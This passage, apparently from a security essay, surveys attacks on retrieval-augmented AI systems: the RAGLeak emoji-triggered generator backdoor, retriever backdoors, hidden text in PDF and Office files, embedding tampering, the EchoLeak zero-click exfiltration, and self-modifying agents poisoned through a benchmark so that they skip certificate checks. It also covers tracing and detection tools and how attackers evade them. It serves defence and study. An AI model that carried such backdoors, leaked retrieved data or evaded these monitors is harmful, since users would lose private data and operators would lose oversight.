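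A poisoned document's text doesn't show how highly the document will rank in retrieval. A reader of the documents Thornton prepared for the network security company could not have known that they would rank first or second. But the harmful advice was in the text, and an auditor who recognised it could have deleted it without knowing how the documents would rank.

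## RAGLeak and hidden text: tampering outside the audited text

An auditor who reads every stored document can still pass a compromised system if the harm comes from something other than the text. The generator or the retriever may contain a backdoor. The text that software extracts from a file may differ from the page a person sees. A stored embedding may not match its passage. These cases resemble Thompson's compiler more closely than a readable false statement does, because the auditor correctly finds clean text and the system misbehaves anyway.

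### A backdoor in the generator

*RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by whoever supplies the generator. The attacker trains a language model, or a small add-on for one, and offers it to other organisations. Public model repositories already carry add-ons made for RAG systems. A company installs the attacker's model or add-on alongside its own retriever and private documents. The attacker controls only the model's training and knows nothing about the documents, but must be able to query the finished system.

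The model answers normally unless a question contains the trigger, an emoji. It then outputs a scrambled copy of the retrieved passages, which the attacker unscrambles with a second language model. Tran and colleagues report that an earlier backdoor of this type leaked documents in up to 94% of attempts. That backdoor didn't scramble the documents, and a filter can catch word-for-word copying by comparing the answer with the passages.

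In one example, the question was about the dates of a golf tournament, and the normal answer gave them. The triggered answer contained most of the retrieved email, including phone numbers and a street address unrelated to the question.

The researchers tested three small models on medical consultations, Enron emails and Python code, with a retriever that returned three documents per question. They counted an attempt as successful if the recovered text scored above 0.5 on ROUGE-L, a measure of textual overlap that runs from 0 to 1.

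| Documents | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Ministral-3-3B | The same models without the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical consultations | 100% | 95% | 91% | 0–1% |
| Enron emails | 73% | 61% | 58% | 0% |
| Python code | 87% | 88% | 86% | 40–44% |

The last row overstates the leak. Programs that do similar jobs look alike, so an ordinary answer to a coding question often overlaps the retrieved code enough to count as a success. The backdoor added 43 to 46 percentage points to the success rate. The largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models that many companies use.

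Unlike Phantom's trigger, RAGLeak's has little effect on which documents the retriever returns. Questions with the emoji added had embeddings with an average similarity of more than 0.998 to the originals. The top three documents stayed the same for 81.4% of the medical questions, 80.5% of the email questions and 86.4% of the coding questions, and in most other cases only one document changed. The generator therefore receives nearly the same passages with and without the trigger but responds differently, so the fault is in the model. Even the retrieval log would look normal, since it would list genuine documents that match the question.

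This system would pass a perfect document audit because none of its documents is poisoned. RAGLeak is therefore good evidence for the weak form of the claim, that passing an inspection does not prove a system clean, but it is no evidence for the strong form, which is about poisoned documents.

The comparison with Thompson is also looser than it appears. Someone who reads a compiler's source code has some reason to think they have checked the compiler, because the binary is supposed to come from that source. But a RAG system's generator isn't built from the documents in the knowledge base, so finding those documents clean isn't evidence that the generator is clean.

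### Finding or removing the generator's backdoor

Tests with ordinary queries would probably miss RAGLeak. On questions without the trigger, the backdoored models' answer-quality scores differed from the clean models' by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Further training on clean data didn't remove the backdoor either. The attack's success rate fell by at most two points on the medical documents and remained between 54% and 86% on the other two collections. This training adjusts the tampered model, so it is more like patching a tampered binary than compiling clean source with an untampered compiler.

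Chen and colleagues had more success with a second model that judges whether each answer fits its question. GPT-5.5 flagged every triggered answer, and a separate copy of the target model flagged 94% to 100% of them. Either check added about a second per question. The study gives no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how many good answers an operator would lose. The triggered answers were also easy to catch because they were scrambled text, which looks nothing like a real answer. A backdoor that produced a fluent wrong answer would presumably get past this check more often.

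Operators can also check a model's signature to confirm that it is the one its supplier released. This would detect a model swapped in transit, but in this scenario the supplier is the attacker, so the signature would be genuine. Operators still need a reason to trust the supplier, such as records of the training data that a third party can check.

An operator who distrusts the generator can replace it with a model from an unrelated supplier. This removes the backdoor without anyone having to find it, much as a clean binary from another machine ended Thompson's experiment, according to Ritchie.

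### Backdoors in the retriever

An attacker could instead tamper with the retriever, as in TrojanRAG, but TrojanRAG still leaves the attacker's text in the store, where an auditor could find it. Tran and colleagues also describe BiasRAG, which tampers with the part of the retriever that embeds questions. It links questions containing the trigger to a chosen demographic group and to concepts associated with bias.

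A tampered retriever could in principle mislead users without any false document, by choosing badly among true ones. For example, it could return an old version of the expenses policy, kept for reference, instead of the current one whenever a certain word appeared. The retrieval log would show the choice, but a reader might not find it suspicious. Running the same questions through an unrelated retriever would help, but untampered retrievers also return different results, so a difference would only be a reason to look more closely.

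### When the page and the extracted text differ

An attacker who can only submit documents can also hide harmful text from an auditor. White text on a white background is one of many ways to make the extracted text differ from the page a person sees.

In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) define what a good extraction must achieve. Let *V*(*D*) be the set of claims a person can see in a document *D*, and *X*ₑ(*D*) the set of claims in the text that an extractor *e* produces.

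- The extraction is sound if *X*ₑ(*D*) contains no important claim that is missing from *V*(*D*) or contradicts it.
- It is complete if it omits nothing from *V*(*D*) whose absence would change the result of the user's task.

PDFs can fail on both counts. One part of the file determines the shapes on the page, and another can map those shapes to characters so that people can search the text or have it read aloud. The PDF standard doesn't require the two parts to agree.

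Liu and Ming found 25 kinds of mismatch and tested them on 16 sets of PDF software and seven commercial language-model services. Each kind affected at least one set of software, and each service was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 kinds. In several kinds, all the text is visible on the page, but the extractor produces different words or puts them in a different order, so a filter that removes hidden text would not stop them.

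In *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tested 19 techniques for hiding or altering content in Word, HTML and PDF files on five popular document loaders, the programs that bring files into a RAG system. The attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. They also worked on complete RAG systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI's Assistants service, though both companies may have changed their software since July 2025.

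### Word, Excel and PowerPoint

*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) has the most detailed results for Office files. Li ran ten widely used extractors on files with marked text in many places, then checked which marks appeared in the output.

| Format | Extractors tested | Kinds of invisible content that at least one extracted | Kinds of visible content that at least one dropped | Other faults |
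|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 5 | 10 | 1 | 4 extractors changed the reading order of a slide |
| Word | 6 | 4 | 8 | All 6 could join a hidden fragment to a visible word |
| Excel | 7 | 5 | 3 | 6 extractors gave the stored number, not the displayed one |

Microsoft's markitdown extracted nine kinds of invisible content from PowerPoint files. On Word files, python-docx and unstructured each dropped six kinds of visible content, including headers, footers and footnotes. Apache Tika was the only extractor to output the number Excel displays. In Li's example, a budget spreadsheet displays a total of $1,000, but the other six extractors output 1,000,000.

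Li then built five misleading files, none of which contained an instruction to the model, and gave them to four chat assistants and four coding agents in October 2026. The files misled the systems in 64% of 400 trials, and every system failed on at least one file. Google's Gemini assistant failed in every trial and its coding agent Antigravity in 22%. Anthropic's Claude assistant failed in 80% and its coding agent Claude Code in 24%. The more resistant agents unpacked the files and inspected their parts, so how a system reads a file seems to matter more than whose model it uses.

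A controlled test supports this. Li gave three current models the faulty text extracted from four of the files, and all three gave the misleading answer every time. When given a correct version of the text, they all answered correctly.

Most of these trials involved a single uploaded file and no knowledge base. Li also tested Notion, an application built around stored documents, with four language models. Two of the models failed on all five files, while Grok resisted all five because it also examined an image of the displayed page.

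Li argues that the danger is greatest when one person inspects a file and another relies on the model's answer. Audited knowledge bases usually divide the work this way. An auditor approves a page, and months later an employee can receive an answer based on text the auditor never saw.

### Checking the extracted text

An auditor can catch the simplest kind of tampering, a hidden extra sentence, by reading the extracted text in the index instead of the original files. The sentence doesn't appear on the displayed page, but it is visible in the extracted text, where someone who knows the facts can recognise it as false. Examining this text requires only the ability to read it, whereas examining Thompson's compiler binary requires specialist tools and skills.

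But reading the extracted text alone would not reveal every mismatch. One of Li's files is a pump manual with a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi in the footer. If the extractor drops the footer, every remaining sentence is true, and an auditor has no reason to suspect that a safety limit is missing. The budget total of 1,000,000 also looks like an ordinary number. An auditor has to compare the extracted text with the page to find these faults.

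Extracting the text again with an independent tool is one way to do this. It is somewhat like testing a compiler with a second compiler, except that extractors often disagree even when nobody has tampered with them. The five PowerPoint extractors produced three different orders for the same slide. Agreement can also mislead, since six of the seven Excel extractors gave the same wrong total. A program that reads an image of the page provides a better check, because it works from what a person sees.

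*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that does this for PDFs and web pages. The tool first looks for extracted text that resembles an instruction to a language model. It then makes an image of that part of the page, reads the image with character-recognition software, and reports any words that appear in the extracted text but not in the image. Murray used it to find hidden instructions in real research papers, CVs and theses. Nearly all the instructions in the CVs were to recommend the candidate.

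Researchers evaluated each detector in this table on its own collection of files, so the results are not directly comparable. The figures for the last two detectors come from *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026).

| Detector | What it examines | Result on tampered files | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhantomLint | Extracted text and an image of the page | Caught all 26 | About 0.09% |
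| Li's tool, Prism | Extracted text and the text that Office should display | Recovered the displayed text in all 28 additional test files | 2.6% |
| Thienpreecha and Subramanian's detector | The PDF's internal structure and its extracted text | Caught 971 of 973 | 4.0% |
| PromptGuard, a filter made by Meta | Extracted text only | Caught 25% | About 2% |

The PromptGuard result shows how much information can be lost when software extracts plain text from a PDF. The extracted text doesn't show whether a sentence was visible on the page.

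PhantomLint raises the fewest false alarms, about 92 in a store of 100,000 documents, but it makes the comparison only for text that looks like an instruction. With its default settings, it would probably not check a hidden sentence giving a 90-day limit for travel claims. It also detects only added words, so it would miss the lost footer.

Prism handles both additions and omissions. It uses the rules of the file format to work out what Word or Excel would display, which takes about half a millisecond per file. Where the rules don't settle this, it makes images of the page with two programs and compares the results, which takes about 12 seconds. Nearly all presentations need this slower step. Prism doesn't yet cover everything in an Excel file, and in a separate test, text too small to see got past the faster step. Some of its false alarms were real mismatches in harmless files.

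Thienpreecha and Subramanian's detector did well on hiding methods included in its training data but poorly on some others. For one unfamiliar method, it scored the tampered file higher than the clean version in only 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. All the files were artificial one-page PDFs.

An operator can't reject every file with hidden content without losing many ordinary ones. In Li's sample of ordinary files, 71% of presentations had speaker notes and 7% of Word documents contained hidden text. In 7% of spreadsheets, a displayed number differed materially from the stored one. Software can strip hidden elements and unusual characters from web pages before the text is indexed. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on RAG systems, includes both steps among its defences.

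### When an embedding does not match its text

The retriever can rank a passage wrongly even when the extracted text is correct, because it scores the stored embedding and not the words. The survey *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes the index of embeddings among the parts of a RAG system open to attack. Someone with write access to the index could replace a passage's embedding with one made from a different text and leave the passage's own text unchanged.

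Suppose an attacker replaced the embedding of passage A, the real rule on travel claims, with that of passage C, which is about booking flights. In the earlier example, A's score for the question about travel expenses would fall from 0.81 to 0.46. Passage B, with its false 90-day limit, would then easily outrank A. An auditor reading A would find nothing wrong.

A false embedding can keep a true passage from being retrieved or cause an irrelevant one to be retrieved, but it can't add a false statement to the prompt, because the generator receives the passage's text and not its embedding.

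An auditor can check for tampering by embedding each stored passage again and comparing the result with the stored embedding, allowing for small rounding differences. A mismatch could also have an innocent cause, such as an upgrade to the embedding model that missed some documents. But if the embedding model contains a backdoor, it may produce the same false embedding again, and the two will match. Thompson's compiler passes the self-compilation test for the same reason. The auditor therefore needs a copy of the embedding model from a trusted source.

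### What the attacker needs

| Tampering | What the attacker needs | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the generator | Control of the model's training | A generator from an unrelated supplier |
| Backdoor in the retriever | Control of the retriever's training | A different retriever, with new embeddings for every passage |
| Mismatch between page and extracted text | Only a document | Deleting the file and its index entries, or extracting the text correctly |
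| Mismatch between text and embedding | Permission to change the index | New embeddings from a clean model |

An outsider who can supply only a document can succeed only if the text extracted from it differs from what the page shows. This is the best case for the strong form of the claim, because the document itself is poisoned and the harmful text can be missing from the page the auditor reads. But the attack works only against audits that check the page and not the extracted text. It also differs from Thompson's attack in that he had to tamper with the compiler, while the extractor works as its developers designed it.

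None of this tampering copies itself. A generator with RAGLeak's backdoor doesn't build the next generator, so the backdoor ends when the operator installs an unrelated model. Hidden text comes back if the operator rebuilds the index with the same extractor, because the tampered file is still in the store. Thompson's backdoor, by contrast, came back even though the source code was clean.

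## RAGForensics: tracing a wrong answer to its document

A poisoned document can sit in a knowledge base for years without affecting anyone. It can change an answer only by entering the generator's input, which the operator controls and can copy. Investigators can therefore also find the document by starting from a wrong answer and working back to the passages behind it.

### Why retrieval leaves evidence

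The generator writes its answer from the question, the operator's instructions and the top-k passages retrieved from the knowledge base. If none of those passages comes from a given poisoned document, deleting that document would leave the generator's input unchanged, so the document cannot have caused the answer. Cheng and colleagues also start from the requirement that a poisoned document must be retrieved to affect the answer when they design their filter for retrieved passages.

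The argument also covers a document that does harm by displacing another from the top-k. If passage B, with its false 90-day limit, pushes out the real rule, B must itself be in the top-k.

It has two exceptions. Keyword search usually gives a word less weight the more documents contain it, so a document can slightly change other passages' scores even if the retriever never returns it. A passage retrieved for one question can also affect later answers if the system keeps it in the chat history or an agent's memory. The evidence is then in the record of the earlier question.

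A record of everything a generator read includes the poisoned passage word for word, whereas a similar record for Thompson's compiler would not have helped an investigator, because the compiler read clean source code.

### From a possible record to the right document

It is tempting to conclude that operators will catch poisoned documents as soon as they do harm. But four separate things have to go right:

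1. The operator is able to record the passages that the generator receives.
2. The operator does record them and keeps the record.
3. Somebody notices that an answer is bad.
4. An investigator works out which passage was responsible.

The argument about *R*(*q*, *D*) establishes only the first of these. Suppose an employee asks how long they have to claim travel expenses and the system answers 90 days. The employee asked because they didn't know the limit, so they are badly placed to notice the mistake and may learn of it only when the finance department rejects a claim made on day 60. Whether a record exists depends on the system's configuration. Finding the passage is then easy if the system retrieved two passages and harder if it retrieved 50.

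### How RAGForensics works

Research on tracing mostly concerns the last step. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe RAGForensics, which they call the first traceback system for RAG. RAGForensics needs a question and a wrong answer to it, which a user might report with a feedback button. It does not need access to the internals of the retriever or generator.

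1. The retriever returns the top-k passages for the reported question.
2. A language model, acting as a judge, reads each passage separately and decides whether it pushes towards the reported answer.
3. RAGForensics sets aside the passages that do, and counts the others as clean.
4. The retriever searches the remaining documents for the same question, and the judge reads the new results.
5. The process stops once it has found *k* clean passages.

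In the expenses example, with *k* = 2 and a reported answer of 90 days, the trace takes two rounds.

| Round | Passages retrieved | Which support "90 days"? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (30-day limit) and B (90-day limit) | B | Set B aside |
| 2 | A and C (booking flights) | Neither | Stop, with two clean passages |

The repetition matters because an attacker may have added more copies of the false claim than fit in the top-k. Deleting only the retrieved copies would let others take their place.

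The judge's instructions are to ignore whether the passage and the answer are true. It doesn't need the company's real limit, because the person who reported the answer has already said that 90 days is wrong. An auditor may not know that the answer is wrong.

The method therefore depends on the report being right. If someone reported the correct answer, 30 days, as an error, the same procedure would set aside passage A. An attacker could in principle use false reports to get true documents deleted, so an operator should check a traced document against a reliable source before removing it.

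### Accuracy and errors

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. They used two versions of PoisonedRAG and a third attack that puts instructions to the model in the poisoned text. Each attack used five poisoned texts per target question. For each attack on each dataset, they collected 50 questions on which the attack had succeeded. The retriever returned five passages per question, and GPT-4o-mini was both the generator and the judge.

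The ranges below cover the three attacks.

| Dataset | Passages classified correctly | Clean passages flagged | Poisoned passages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 99.2–99.6% | 0.4–1.6% | 0–0.4% |
| HotpotQA | 97.4–98.2% | 1.6–2.4% | 1.2–3.2% |
| MS MARCO | 98.3–99.4% | 1.2–2.7% | 0–0.8% |

A false-positive rate of 2% matters little here, mainly because the reported answer narrows the search from the whole store to a few passages. A trace might examine five poisoned passages and five clean ones, which would produce one false alarm in about ten traces, and roughly 98% of the flagged passages would be poisoned. In an audit of a large store, the same rate would produce an unmanageable number of false alarms.

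A simpler approach is to prompt the generator to identify the passages it used. This missed between 17% and 33% of the poisoned texts for the two versions of PoisonedRAG, so it is a poor substitute for tracing.

The researchers also tried two attacks designed to mislead the judge. In one, the poisoned text included a false statement about its purpose, and in the other it included the correct answer alongside the wrong one. RAGForensics still classified at least 96.4% of passages correctly.

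Deleting the traced passages stopped the system from giving the attacker's answer on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, but on HotpotQA it still gave that answer for 6% to 12% of the questions. After the deletions, the system answered only 40% to 84% of the questions correctly, depending on the dataset and attack. Zhang and colleagues then added a text with the correct answer and a special marker, and told the generator to prefer marked text, which raised accuracy to between 96% and 100%. They describe this as a defensive use of a backdoor technique, but an attacker who learned the marker could presumably use it too.

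The generator may give a wrong answer because it learned something false in training, not because a document was poisoned. RAGForensics tests for this by deleting the traced passages and asking the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, the operator concludes that poisoning was not the cause, but that conclusion is safe only if the trace found all the poisoned passages.

RAGForensics is also limited to attacks meant to produce a particular wrong answer. If poisoned documents make a system give random wrong answers, the reported answer may not be traceable to any one of them.

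### A judge that the document can mislead

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), by the seven RAGForensics researchers and two others, found a serious weakness in RAGForensics. It tested the system against a wider range of attacks and compared it with a new system, RAGOrigin. The results below are for Natural Questions. The last two columns show how often each attack still succeeded after the researchers deleted the passages each system had traced.

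| Attack | Missed by RAGForensics | Missed by RAGOrigin | Success after RAGForensics | Success after RAGOrigin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BadRAG | 79% | 0% | 78% | 0% |
| Phantom | 79% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

On HotpotQA, RAGForensics missed 87% of the Phantom texts. Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to the instructions in the poisoned texts. The judge is a language model, so instructions in the passages it reads can influence its verdict too.

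This resembles the subverted disassembler that Wheeler says Thompson used at Bell Labs, because in both cases the attack affects the tool an investigator uses to look for it. However, a person who opened the retrieved passages could still read the instructions. The failure also undermines the test for innocent errors, because an operator who deleted what RAGForensics found and asked the question again would usually get the same bad answer and wrongly conclude that no document was responsible.

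RAGOrigin first determines how far down the ranking to look, and it doesn't ask a model to judge each passage. It gives the passages to the generator in separate groups of *k* and checks whether each group reproduces the reported wrong answer. It stops when half of the groups tested so far have not reproduced it. If the first two groups reproduce the answer and the next two don't, it examines all four groups, or 20 passages when *k* = 5.

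It then gives each passage *u* three scores. *ES* is the similarity between the embeddings of the passage and the question. *SC* measures how much better a small language model can predict the question after reading the passage, and *GC* measures how probable the passage makes the wrong answer. RAGOrigin converts each score to a common scale, based on its average and spread among the candidates, and takes the mean:

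responsibility(*u*) = (*ES*(*u*) + *SC*(*u*) + *GC*(*u*)) / 3

Finally, a clustering algorithm divides the candidates into two groups by this score, and RAGOrigin labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned. This avoids setting a fixed threshold, but one group will score higher even when no passage is poisoned, so somebody has to decide separately whether poisoning caused the error.

RAGOrigin needs to look beyond the top-k passages. When the researchers restricted it to the top five, it missed 80% of the Phantom texts and 48% of the PoisonedRAG ones. One likely reason is that an attack often fills all five places, and a method that always sorts passages into two groups then has to label some of the poisoned texts as clean.

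Across five datasets and nine attacks, RAGOrigin flagged at most 3% of the clean passages it examined and missed at most 1% of the poisoned ones. A trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight large GPUs and cost less than a tenth of a cent. The researchers also altered the poisoned texts in three ways meant to defeat RAGOrigin, but it still classified at least 97% of passages correctly on Natural Questions.

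These results provide less evidence about hidden triggers than the name Phantom suggests. The researchers added five poisoned texts for each target question and then reported that same question. Phantom succeeded on 92% to 100% of the questions but on none in an earlier benchmark, so the version tested here probably targeted individual questions rather than a trigger word.

Still, tracing should in principle work well on a trigger-gated document, because the question that produced the bad answer contains the trigger. An investigator who repeats that question word for word should retrieve the document again, but shortening the question or tidying its wording might remove the trigger and leave the document unretrieved.

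### Checking passages before the answer appears

Traceback usually begins after harm has occurred. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin both start from a wrong answer that someone has already received and perhaps acted on. A filter that runs during retrieval can act before the user sees anything, but it has to work without knowledge of which answer is wrong.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* makes this criticism of RAGForensics and offers a screening method called TRACE. TRACE looks for words that strongly influence the model and recur across several retrieved passages, since texts made for PoisonedRAG tend to repeat the attacker's answer. In one configuration, TRACE flagged 95% to 100% of poisoned questions with three small models. RAGForensics flagged 85% to 99% with the same models as judges, and took longer.

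Reliable documents also repeat one another. When configured to balance missed attacks against false alarms, TRACE flagged about 13% of ordinary clean questions. The rate was 39% for 17 questions where at least three clean passages supported the correct answer. Agreement among documents is normally a reason to trust an answer, but TRACE cannot distinguish agreement among reliable documents from agreement among poisoned ones.

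### A test of stealth

Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) look for the opposite pattern, in which one passage outweighs the rest. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, they argue that a few poisoned passages can override many clean ones only if they have an unusually large influence on the answer, which should be detectable.

They define stealth with a game between an attacker and a defender, run by a neutral arbiter.

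1. The arbiter picks a question and retrieves a clean set of passages for it.
2. The attacker supplies poisoned passages, up to a fixed share of the set, and the arbiter makes a second set that includes them.
3. The arbiter gives the defender the question and both sets in random order.
4. The defender guesses which set is poisoned.

A defender who guesses at random wins half the time, so the defender's advantage is

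advantage = |Pr(defender wins) − 1/2|

An attack is perfectly stealthy if no defender with realistic computing power has any advantage. This is a demanding standard for the attacker, but the defender in the game also has a clean version of the same retrieval for comparison, which a real operator lacks.

The defender in the study uses attention weights. As a language model writes, it computes how much each new token draws on each token in its input. The researchers add up the answer's attention weights for each passage and divide by the total for all passages. If the resulting shares are very uneven, the defender guesses that the set of passages is poisoned.

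Suppose the retriever returns ten passages. In a clean set, each might receive between 9% and 11% of the attention, for a variance of about 1. If a poisoned passage receives 28% and the other nine receive 8% each, the variance is

(18² + 9 × 2²) / 10 = 36

The study's threshold is 26.2, so a filter using it would remove the passage with 28%. These shares are invented, but in the experiments the poisoned passage tended to receive much more attention than the others.

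The defender picked the poisoned set 78% of the time on average, an advantage of 0.28 over guessing. Depending on the model, questions and attack, the rate ranged from 41%, which is worse than guessing, to 99%. All these figures are for attacks that had succeeded against an undefended system.

Choudhary and colleagues treat attention as an easily computed indicator that happens to work against attackers who weren't trying to evade detection. They don't claim that it measures what caused an answer.

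### How well the attention filter works

The filter removes the passage with the largest share if the variance exceeds the threshold. In the main tests, one of ten passages was poisoned and the filter could remove at most one. The table shows results on RealtimeQA, a set of news questions, for three of the five models. The ranges cover three ways of adding up the attention.

| Model | Type of poison | Attack success without the filter | With the filter |
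|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Instruction | 88.2% | 1.6–5.0% |
| GPT-4o | Instruction | 33.4% | 4.8–7.0% |
| GPT-4o | PoisonedRAG text | 26.6% | 9.2–11.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | Instruction | 49.6% | 10.3–25.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | PoisonedRAG text | 17.0% | 8.6–20.3% |

The filter made a large difference for most models but was unreliable with DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI does not give users access to GPT-4o's attention weights, so the researchers used those of a smaller open model, Mistral-7B, which worked fairly well.

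On clean questions, the filter removed a passage from about 24% of the sets. Because nine other passages remained, accuracy without an attack fell by only 4% to 6% on average. But the same error rate would make the filter useless as an alarm. Suppose a poisoned document affects 100 of a million questions, as with the rare trigger discussed earlier. Even if the filter caught all 100, it would also remove a passage from about 240,000 clean sets, too many to investigate.

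Attackers who know about the filter do better. The researchers searched for wording that still produces the wrong answer but spreads the attention more evenly. Against the filter, these attacks succeeded on 10% to 35% of questions, averaging 22%, although each setting had only 20 questions. The attacker needed access to the model and the exact clean passages, and in the slowest setting one poisoned passage took more than five hours to compute. These requirements rule out many attackers today, but someone who cares about one important answer might accept them.

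Choudhary and colleagues think the conflict between stealth and effectiveness is fundamental. They leave open whether an attacker could hide the mark so well that no practical amount of computing would find it.

The researchers also set out conditions for the argument. The poisoned passages must be a minority of those retrieved. In the original PoisonedRAG tests on Natural Questions, nearly all the retrieved passages were the attacker's, so no passage needed to outweigh the rest. The clean passages must also agree on the right answer, and at least two of them must contain it.

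Many company knowledge bases would not meet the second condition. If only passage A states the 30-day limit and the other nine passages are about booking flights and hotels, a model that answers correctly should give most of its attention to A. The filter might then remove the only passage with the correct rule.

### D-SCAN

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, published in August, use a similar signal in a detector called D-SCAN. They divide the attention each document receives by its length, convert the results into shares *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, and calculate the entropy:

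*H* = −Σ *w*ᵢ ln *w*ᵢ

Entropy is highest when the shares are equal. Five documents with 20% each give an entropy of 1.61. If two of them receive 40% each and the other three split the rest evenly, it falls to 1.27. D-SCAN combines entropy with other measures of attention in a simple classifier, which the researchers train on clean and poisoned examples.

They tested it on three sets of questions that require information from more than one document. Each clean input had five retrieved documents. To make a poisoned input, the researchers replaced two of the five with texts generated by PoisonedRAG. Because they inserted the poisoned texts directly, the tests don't measure how often an attack would get its texts retrieved in the top-k.

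AUC in this table is the chance that the detector scores a random poisoned input higher than a random clean one, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Questions | AUC with ten answers per question | AUC with one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2Wiki | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Musique | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The single-answer figures are closer to normal use, since most systems generate one answer. In that setting, Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model used as a detector without special training, had a slightly higher F1 score than D-SCAN on all three sets. The benefit of looking at attention is therefore modest in these tests. Ren and colleagues also used equal numbers of clean and poisoned inputs, which is far from the balance in a real system, and did not test attackers who try to spread the attention.

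D-SCAN had one clear advantage over traceback because it also detected poisoned documents when the model did not give the attacker's intended answer. It could therefore warn an operator about an attack that had not yet harmed anyone.

In the study, the model also gave its own words higher probabilities when the input was poisoned than when it was clean. A wrong answer caused by poisoning may therefore sound at least as certain as a right one, so users may get little warning from its tone.

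### Observable does not mean observed

A sceptic could accept everything above and still doubt that it protects anyone, because a retrieval log helps only if someone reads it. The PWB group at Bell Labs could have examined Thompson's binary at any time, but the backdoor lasted until something drew their attention to it.

The objection is right about the practical problem, and a rough calculation shows where the weakness lies. Suppose an operator keeps complete records, one in 50 people who receive the false 90-day limit notices and reports it, and a trace then finds the right document 98% of the time. The chance that any one wrong answer exposes the document is

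0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196

so on average about 51 employees would receive the wrong limit before a trace succeeded. With perfect tracing the figure would be 50. If one in ten people reported the error, it would be about ten. Better tracing methods can therefore do little for an operator whose users rarely recognise a wrong answer.

How often users notice a wrong answer depends on the attack. A hostile remark is obvious, but a plausible false number is much harder to notice. An operator could catch more wrong answers by having experts check a sample of real answers, or by checking answers to the most important questions against current official documents.

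The record itself is a smaller problem. OWASP advises operators to keep unalterable retrieval logs to help them respond quickly to suspicious behaviour, but it doesn't specify what a log entry should contain or how long to keep it.

RAGForensics and RAGOrigin both repeat the retrieval rather than use a log. That works if the knowledge base hasn't changed since the user asked, but if somebody has edited or deleted the document, or changed the embedding model, the same question may retrieve different passages. An attacker with continuing access could also remove a poisoned document after it had caused a wrong answer. A useful log would therefore hold the exact question, any rewritten version that the retriever used, the text of each retrieved passage with its source, and the answer.

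Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle. Ten English passages of 800 tokens each take up about 32 kilobytes, so logging them for a million questions would take around 32 gigabytes before compression. Privacy is a stronger objection, because the log puts confidential passages in one place and becomes a target for attackers.

### EchoLeak: what users and operators could see

The case study *EchoLeak* describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and files. According to the study, an outsider could use a single email to make Copilot send out private data, without any action by the user. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that the flaw was in Copilot's RAG tool and had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

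A mailbox is an unusual knowledge base because anyone who knows the address can add a document to it. A company could audit all its files and still be exposed to an email that arrived an hour later.

Information Security Buzz describes the attack as involving "no clicks, no downloads, no warnings", so users had nothing to notice. The harm was a leak, which need not have involved a wrong answer. A traceback system that starts only when a user reports an error would never have run.

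A customer's administrators could have found the email in the mailbox, but they would have had no particular reason to look for it. Microsoft ran the retrieval and the model, so it was in the best position to record the email entering the model's input and data leaving the system. Microsoft's existing defences, including a filter for this kind of attack, did not stop the attack.

Outside researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw by looking for one. They reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, according to Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory in June, in which it rated the flaw as critical and, as SecurityWeek reported, told customers they did not need to do anything. Microsoft also said nobody had exploited it in a real attack. Customers would have found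 that hard to check, because the most useful evidence would have been in records Microsoft controlled.

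## Self-modifying agents and agent memory: tampering that copies itself forward

Deleting an ordinary poisoned document ends the harm, but Thompson's backdoor copied itself into each new compiler. Tampering can copy itself in a similar way in an AI system that later reads or runs its own output. Some coding agents rewrite their own instructions, some assistants save notes for later sessions, and an email that one assistant drafts can end up in another's knowledge base.

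### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

A coding agent is a language model together with the software around it, including its standing instructions and the tools it can call. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, studied three research systems in which the model stays the same but the agent rewrites the software around it. Each system repeats the same cycle:

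1. The current agent attempts a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with automatic scoring.
2. A model reads the record of those attempts and proposes a change to the agent.
3. The agent makes the change, which produces a new version.
4. The system scores the new version and builds mainly on versions that did well.

The attacker in the study controls the benchmark but not the agent or the model. They might, for example, publish a new benchmark or circulate an altered copy of a well-known one.

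Roesner and Kohno's main benchmark had five tasks, each of which was to write a function that fetches a web page over HTTPS. Such a function normally checks the server's certificate to make sure it has reached the real server. No recognised authority had issued the test servers' certificates, so a function could pass only by skipping the check. Skipping it can be reasonable for a company's internal servers, but a program that always skips it lets an attacker intercept its traffic. A clean version of the benchmark differed only in using valid certificates.

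After letting each agent evolve for several generations, the researchers gave it ten ordinary tasks involving public websites with valid certificates, and it solved each task three times. The table shows how many of the 30 solutions skipped the check in each run.

| System | Model | After the poisoned benchmark | After the clean benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
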